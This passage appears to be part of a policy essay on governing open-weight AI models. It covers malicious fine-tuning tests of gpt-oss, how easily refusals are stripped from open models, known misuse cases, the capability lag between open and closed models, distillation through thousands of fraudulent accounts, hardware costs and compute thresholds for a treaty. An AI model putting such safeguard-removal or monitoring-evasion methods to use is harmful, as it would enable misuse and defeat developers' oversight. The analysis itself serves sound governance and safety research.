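The hacking results were weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, and its score on harder ones rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would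 risk detection by doing so on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. Since OpenAI wanted to publish the model, independent researchers would ideally have repeated the work. The design was fairly demanding, though. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably understated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also say they may have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were small and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out.

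That filtering seems to have had little effect. OpenAI removed some harmful material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed the relevant documents much more thoroughly, which may explain why their filter worked and OpenAI's apparently didn't.

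The larger problem is that the finding is from mid-2025. It shows that a well-funded attacker could not make that model much more dangerous than what was already available, but this may not hold for a stronger model. As models improve, pre-training supplies more of the dangerous ability, and removing refusals is enough to expose it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous ability increases when its safeguards are removed. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace.

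Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it maliciously before release. Tse and colleagues now call such tests a necessary step. They describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the company time to find and address problems before the weights were public, though it was still assessing the safety of its own model.

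### Misuse outside the laboratory

The evidence of real misuse is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues cite reports, including one from the Internet Watch Foundation, that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Causing this harm requires little expertise, and the harm grows with the number of users. It is also the clearest case of free copying and easy modification together causing serious damage.

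There is less evidence on cybercrime. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but the existence of such models does not show how much harm they have done. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and ran the commands it got back. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The hackers had not modified or downloaded the model, since the malware reached it through Hugging Face's servers. A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype.

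Military use is also hard to establish. The allegations about Meta's models that Özcan and colleagues cite arose from research papers. In one 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, described a chatbot for military questions based on Llama, but this falls far short of proving that the army used it. There is even less public evidence that armed groups have modified open models, although UNIDIR and others have warned that they could.

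In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this was no evidence of safety because the models were improving quickly. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the main worry. They also note that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so some of the resulting harm might be recorded under the closed models.

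Few cases of misuse would probably be known even if misuse were common, because publishers of open weights cannot see what people ask the models. Police and security companies find some cases by examining malware or seized computers, but text generated at home leaves little trace. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare. It is somewhat better evidence that no open model has yet enabled a mass-casualty attack, because investigators would look closely at how the attackers had prepared.

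### What a treaty could require of developers

Anyone with modest skills can remove the refusals from a small or medium-sized open model, and anyone else can download a version with them already removed. A treaty that allowed developers to publish dangerous models as long as they trained them to refuse harmful requests would therefore not stop determined users. Refusal training would still discourage casual users, which helps limit harms that grow with total use. But the abuse images show that this benefit shrinks once modified versions are easy to find.

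A treaty could instead set conditions on what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals and fine-tuned it for harm. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open models this way, with lower limits than for closed models because developers cannot monitor or withdraw open ones. OpenAI's study shows that such a test is practical. A computing budget of a few million dollars is small next to the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues estimate for developing a leading system. But the test has to take place before publication, so inspectors would need access to weights that the developer still regards as secret. The same conflict between inspection and secrecy made governments reject other arms-control agreements.

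The treaty would also need a fixed limit. OpenAI asked partly whether gpt-oss was much more dangerous than existing open models. If every developer asks only that question, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Ten releases that each scored 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability would raise the score by 30 points without any single large step. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

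Filtering training data is the more promising requirement, at least for biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. Few governments would gain from giving amateurs help with pathogens, so rival states might agree to leave that material out of training data. Each could then check the others' published models by trying to retrain them to give such help. Medical researchers who needed the missing knowledge could get it through supervised access to closed models. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a similar rule for hacking, since they want that ability for themselves and defenders need it.

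If a harmful version of a model appeared, investigators might be able to tell which model it came from. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct the family tree of related models from their weights alone. These methods could show a treaty body which developer's safeguards had failed, but they would not identify the person who removed them.

No test can prove that a model is safe to publish. O'Brien and colleagues say that experiments like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because someone may later find a better attack. A model published after passing every test in 2026 would still be available to anyone who found such an attack in 2028. Treaty limits would need to leave a wide margin for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

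## How soon open models catch up and what hardware they need

The open-weight models closest to the frontier need a rack of data-centre chips, and the ones that fit on a laptop are further behind. People who say that AI spreads too fast for a treaty often claim that open-weight models soon match closed ones and that anyone can run them at home, but each claim is partly true of different models.

### How researchers measure the lag

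Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag on a given day, its researchers take the highest-scoring one and find the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months between January and May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

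"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. The researchers recalculate the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. On the stricter test, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

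The researchers also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same data can support a lag of either four months or more than eight.

An independent tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), shows the same problem using an index published by the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. A short lag in months can hide a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved quickly.

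The lag has also changed over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek published a capable reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's first one, though it did not fully catch up.

### The lag in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking alone. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far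 as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had found lags of six to ten months when it tested open models from 2025.

AISI said its study could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large gains in hacking that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It also said that the results support no conclusions about other abilities. The test networks had no defenders, so the results don't show how well open or closed models would do against a well-protected company.

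Tests of Kimi K3 soon gave a partial answer. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the American models reached it on 20 of the flaws.

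K3 completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed, while GLM-5.2 had typically stalled around step 11. K3's results on the hardest attacks contradict a Lawfare newsletter from a month earlier, which argued that open models had closed the gap and that the debate over restricting Mythos was therefore moot.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags than Epoch's four months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a general measure. Another study, of hacking, found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4 AI. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long each task in that study would take a person. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results. In September 2026 open models were about seven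 months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, was six to seven months behind.

### Why a benchmark can mislead

Epoch's researchers think their figure may understate the gap for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

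The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. Moonshot AI reports on *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, that the model scored 67.5 on a software engineering test, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came close to its American rivals on that test but scored less than half as much as they did in the government test. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from.

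A benchmark can also make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and said it had probably slightly underestimated them. Someone planning an attack could fine-tune an open model for the task.

Safeguards on closed models complicate the comparison further. Moonshot reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 35.0 on a test of long programming projects, compared with 42.0 for K3. But Claude's service had diverted 35% of the tasks to a fallback, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered the score. In another Moonshot test, 10 of 80 tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's protections against hacking. These results understate what the closed models can do, but they fairly reflect what an ordinary user can get from them. A weaker open model may be the most capable one available to a user whom the closed models refuse.

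For many commercial purposes, the remaining gap hardly matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. The gap may also matter little for dangerous uses that require only a certain level of capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, once an open model reaches that level. For these uses, the lag is the time between the first closed model reaching that level and the first open model doing so.

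AISI describes this short interval as time for defenders to prepare. Commey modelled withholding on the assumption that sophisticated adversaries would wait about a year for a substitute, and the results favoured giving defenders a head start of 1.7 years. If the general measurements apply to dangerous abilities, an open substitute would arrive in roughly half a year, so foreign releases would end that head start early.

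### How distillation shortens the lag

To distil a stronger model, a company sends it many questions and fine-tunes its own model on the answers. The most useful answers include step-by-step reasoning. The company can also have the stronger model grade answers from the model being trained, then use the grades for further training. Distillation is much cheaper than working out how to produce the same abilities from scratch, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments.

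In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
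| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Coding, and agents that use tools and computers |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and coordinating tools |

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It said MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic found it, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If Anthropic's account is right, a closed model's lead starts to shrink almost as soon as customers can use it.

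Anthropic's post includes no response from the accused companies and too little evidence for outsiders to check the accusations. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in blaming their progress on copying. Fortune (2026) described the line between wrongdoing and standard industry practice as blurred. Anthropic says that distillation is legitimate and that AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that competitors distilled Claude without permission and used false accounts to do so.

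The size of the campaigns suggests that distillation can add to a company's own training but cannot replace it. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens, which is enough to fine-tune a large model but far too little to pre-train one. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train models with only 6.9 billion weights. Moonshot also reports that design changes made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient to scale up than its predecessor, and the company could hardly have learned those changes from Claude's answers.

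Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because collecting and using a stronger model's answers on this scale takes advanced chips. But distillation also lets a company with fewer chips get closer to the frontier than it would through its own research. No one knows how much longer the lag would be without distillation, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

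A treaty that only kept weights private would not fully contain a model's abilities, because customers who buy access can use distillation to copy some of them into another model. Outsiders cannot distil a model that only its developer can use. Governments could ask companies to share evidence about suspicious accounts, as Anthropic says it now does with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

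### The memory a model needs

Kimi K3's 4-bit weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models. Holding them in memory would take 49 of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory. At $2,500 each, roughly their price in 2025, the cards would cost more than $120,000. At full load, they would draw about 28 kilowatts, as much as ten electric kettles.

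Quantisation offers little further help, since Moonshot already trained the model to work at about 4 bits and publishes the weights that way.

K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of the 896 groups for each token. Producing a token therefore takes only 104 billion weights. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because the next token may need different experts.

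Someone willing to wait could therefore run K3 on much cheaper equipment by keeping the weights in ordinary memory. The computer has to read the active weights, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits, for every token. A server that reads 300 GB a second could produce at most about six tokens a second, which is slow but usable for one person. A laptop that reads the weights from a fast solid-state drive at 7 GB a second would need more than seven seconds per token. K3 always reasons before it answers, which lengthens its replies, and a 10,000-token reply would take the laptop about 20 hours.

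Even the server is expensive. ModemGuides' *Kimi K2.7-Code Is Open-Source. Running It Yourself Is Another Story* (2026) notes that the smallest published version of K2.6, which has a trillion weights, is 340 GB and needs more than 350 GB of memory, and that a shortage has sharply raised memory prices in 2026. K3 has 2.8 times as many weights, so it would take up about 950 GB after the same compression.

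Companies that serve K3 to customers use data-centre chips. NVIDIA's guide to running the model, *Kimi-K3*, uses 32 of its H200 chips or 16 of its newer GB200 chips for one copy. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its MI355X chips, which have far more memory. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because chips with fast links to one another work more efficiently. Most of these chips come from the few suppliers on which the reply to the treaty objection depends.

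### What runs on one machine

The table compares K3 with smaller open models. The scores are from Epoch's May 2026 index, in which the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4.

| Model | Released | Weights | Size at 4 bits | 32 GB cards needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b** | August 2025 | 120 billion | 60 GB | 2 | 140.8 |
| **Qwen 3.5 Flash** | February 2026 | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 1 | 144.9 |
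| **Kimi K2.6** | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 | 151.6 |
| **Kimi K3** | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 44 | Not yet released |

Qwen 3.5 Flash fits on a single card, but it scored 14 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, while K2.6 scored 8 points below it. Qwen's score lies between those of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and o3, released in April 2025. By that measure, Qwen was at least ten months behind the frontier when it came out, about twice K2.6's lag. The scores are uncertain by several points in each direction, and Epoch tested the version of Qwen that Alibaba hosts, which may differ slightly from the downloadable one.

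Epoch's August 2025 study of home computers found that the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the study, gives lags of six or seven months on three benchmarks. The lag was 12 months on LMArena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Epoch took about 40 billion weights as the limit for an RTX 5090. It warned that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The ten-month lag for Qwen 3.5 Flash falls within the same range, which suggests that the lag for home machines hasn't shrunk much, although the two methods differ.

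Models that run on phones are much further behind. The investor Tunguz notes that one of them, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, matched GPT-4o on a coding benchmark 23 months after GPT-4o's release. That benchmark consists of short exercises, so the match is weak evidence that the two models are equal on harder tasks.

The hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling quickly. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, which came out six months earlier and is more than three times as large. A treaty that treated models as safe to publish because they needed a data centre would rely on a temporary obstacle. If the lags of K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 Flash held for a dangerous ability, open models would have it on data-centre hardware after about five months and on a single home graphics card after about ten. Governments would have about five months between those two points when controlling data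 centres could limit its use.

### Renting a model someone else runs

Few people who use K3 need to own any of this hardware. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven companies selling access, most for $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million received. At that price, a 10,000-token answer costs 15 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of five to ten each year.

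Hacking with open models is cheap too. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. A criminal group could easily afford these amounts, and renting removes most of the practical barrier that K3's size creates.

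Renting restores some of the oversight lost through publication, because a company that hosts an open model receives every request and can police its users much as the developer of a closed model does. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. Moonshot could use that agreement to require monitoring, although the condition looks mainly commercial.

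Smaller hosts don't need such an agreement. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one firm began serving the model on its release day "without a partner deal". If one host turns a user away, the user can try another, perhaps in a country that requires no checks.

A user can also rent chips and run a private copy. Hyperstack did this with K3 on 32 older Nvidia H100 chips for $64 an hour, and the model was ready to answer questions 11 minutes after the software started. The chips' owner knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are used, but usually not what the customer asks. Governments could require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting that many chips, as banks must for account holders. These checks would identify the renter, but a single hour of use would look much like ordinary business.

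Anthropic's experience shows the limits of monitoring, even when a company controls the model and wants to stop abuse. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic closed. Anthropic eventually noticed the distillation campaigns because of the huge number of similar requests. Monitoring by hosts would probably catch mass-produced fraud in the same way, but it could easily miss one careful person asking a few questions about a pathogen.

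## How concentrated frontier training and large-scale use are

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but only a few organisations have the money and chips to train one of the strongest. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, so someone may well have done a larger run.

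### What the largest runs cost

A run's compute can be turned into money with a formula that Epoch AI uses:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip since 2022, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If an H100 averages 35% of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. It would last 12 weeks on 200,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the size, would cost about $16 million.

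Published estimates of past training costs differ by a factor of about two. Belfield puts GPT-2 at $50,000, GPT-3 at $2.1 million and GPT-4 at $41 million, while *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts GPT-4 at $60 million to $100 million. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Some earlier projections put the cost of a run at $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, so run costs have grown more slowly than the industry expected. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites growth of 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027.

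The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Research staff account for another quarter to half of development costs. A company that already knows which methods work can skip many of the experiments, which is one reason followers spend less than leaders.

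### How many developers and countries can do it

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Epoch estimated that only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of these estimates are rough. Where Epoch inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores, its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might also have reached the 10²⁵ threshold.

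The number of developers therefore depends heavily on where a treaty sets its threshold. If each developer had a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model, as assumed in the earlier weakest-link calculation, the chance of at least one doing so would be 46% with 12 developers and 23% with five. The list is more than a year old, and many more companies could now afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at $16 million.

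Far fewer developers can compete at the frontier. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total speed. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, such as 1.0 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind.

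Even so, these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements, run smaller companies' models and serve open-weight ones. The leaders' share is likely to grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of that compute and kept expanding a third faster than the world total, they would hold about 80% within five years.

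Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A government could therefore also limit a developer's training through the companies that own the compute it rents.

Most known AI computing power is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15%. China's share had appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but the researchers were unsure whether this was real or a result of patchy data. A newer estimate from customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China,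 including the chips China makes itself. The two methods give similar results, though both may miss some Chinese capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the supercomputer figures for China as lower bounds because the country discloses so little.

Individual sites differ even more. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, compared with about 130,000 at Alibaba's large site in Zhangbei. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

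Pilz and colleagues point out that companies rent computing power across borders, so a data centre's users may be in another country. American dominance may also weaken as American companies build data centres abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the Emirati company G42, could hold 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. A treaty on large training runs would still need far fewer signatures than most treaties, because the United States and China account for nearly all the frontier training compute in Epoch's database, according to Poleg.

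### The chip supply chain, step by step

The main steps in making an AI chip are design, lithography, fabrication and adding memory. Only a few companies can do each step, and China is behind in all four.

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design them. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei to make 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

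Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones, and export controls keep them out of China. Epoch does not expect China to have its own until after 2030.

**Fabrication.** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips. Its process for Nvidia's newest generation of chips fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

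AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all of it. Memory supply is now the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output, which has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, that output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would reach only about 11%.

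These figures compare arithmetic speed, and Huawei is closer on other measures. Its 950DT chip may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a leading Nvidia chip, and bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates answers. Export controls may therefore limit training in China more than use.

A concentrated supply chain gives governments leverage only while they choose to use it. By February 2026 the United States had begun licensing one class of chips just below the frontier for sale to China. Licences cap shipments at 50% of those to American users and require exporters to know who the final users are, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce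 domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those exports would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year.

### What scale adds to a model

One person with one copy of Kimi K3 can have it do one job at a time, while a developer with a large data centre can run tens of thousands of copies as agents at once. An agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, which would cost about $65 at K3's price of $15 per million. Ten thousand agents would cost $650,000 a day, or almost $240 million a year, before counting the text they read.

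At $2 per chip-hour, $650,000 would rent about 13,500 H100s for a day, which is less than 1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. A company of OpenAI's size could run a huge number of agents for months on spare capacity, but few others could. The strongest models also cost more to use each year, even though the price of a token keeps falling. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models do much more work on each question.

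But a criminal group does not need months. It could rent 10,000 agents for a day, or use a cheaper model. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, so 10,000 attempts would cost $11,900. Generating a million scam messages of 300 tokens each would cost $4,500, even at K3's price. The supply of phone numbers, accounts and ways to collect the money is more likely to limit fraudsters than the cost of generating text.

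The table sorts some dangers by how much compute they take. The entries are judgements, based on the costs above and in earlier sections.

| Danger | Compute it takes | What control of large data centres could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Guiding an amateur through making a pathogen** | One copy for a few hours | Almost nothing once the weights are public |
| **Breaking into one organisation** | One long run, or a few hundred attempts | Little |
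| **Mass-produced scams and propaganda** | Very little for text, more for video | Little for text |
| **Attacking thousands of programs at once** | Thousands of long runs, perhaps millions of dollars | Slow the attackers and give defenders priority |
| **Automating AI research, or much of an army or economy** | Hundreds of thousands of chips, for months | A great deal |

Control over data centres is therefore most useful against dangers from states and large companies, such as one side gaining a decisive lead by automating its own research. Automated research could also turn a temporary lead in chips into a lasting lead in AI capability, so the two powers with the most chips have their own reason to negotiate over data centres.

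### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. Chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

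If training costs fall by a factor of k each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $1 billion ÷ kᵗ in t years.

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **1** | $333 million | $167 million |
| **2** | $111 million | $28 million |
| **3** | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| **4** | $12 million | $772,000 |
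| **5** | $4.1 million | $129,000 |

At the slower rate, a university department or a wealthy cult could afford in five years to create a dangerous ability that only a few giant companies can create today. At the faster rate, creating it would cost less than many houses. The real rate could be lower, particularly if the easy improvements run out. A newcomer would still need data and skilled staff, but could save money by distilling someone else's model.

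Meanwhile the frontier also advances, because leading companies use the same improvements and spend more. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 2.4 times a year, its rate since 2016, it would rise from $1 billion to $80 billion in five years. If the amount of training a dollar buys also kept tripling each year, each dollar would buy 243 times as much as today. The largest run would then use about 19,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest. Spending may never reach that level. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres is already near $1 trillion, and Epoch doubts that it can keep growing at the recent pace unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

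The largest companies could stay far ahead while the capabilities of earlier frontier models became cheap. That would preserve a state's military or commercial lead, but it would not help with harms that require only a fixed level of capability, such as a model guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, though better models might help develop a vaccine.

A treaty meant to keep a fixed level of ability out of general reach would have to lower its compute limit every year as algorithms improve. Suppose it banned unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size takes 111,000 H100s for a month, which inspectors could hardly miss. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the limit after five years would have to be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 460 chips for a month. If it fell sixfold a year, the limit would have to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 14 chips for a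 month, which fit in two ordinary servers.

Regulators would also lose track of whom they were regulating. Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, but warns that the true number could easily be four times higher at levels far below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The panel would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But it would learn that less compute was enough only after someone had trained such a model, and if the developer had published the weights, lowering the limit would come too late for that model. Governments could instead try to slow the decline in the compute needed by restricting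 research on training methods. Companies already keep many of these methods secret for commercial reasons, but the American attempt to control cryptography research in the 1970s suggests that enforcing such secrecy on everyone else would be hard.

### Training spread over many sites

Compute limits are easiest to enforce when a large training run happens in one huge building. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine the weight adjustments each has calculated, which requires very fast connections. For a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes over a one-gigabit internet line. A run can involve many thousands of these exchanges.

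Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each site train alone for a hundred or more steps before it shares its results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines in several countries. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Google had already trained a frontier model across several data centres, but over its own fast network. Epoch AI thinks developers may spread their runs over more clusters as it becomes harder to make each run longer. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) proposes using devices outside data centres, but this is still only an idea.

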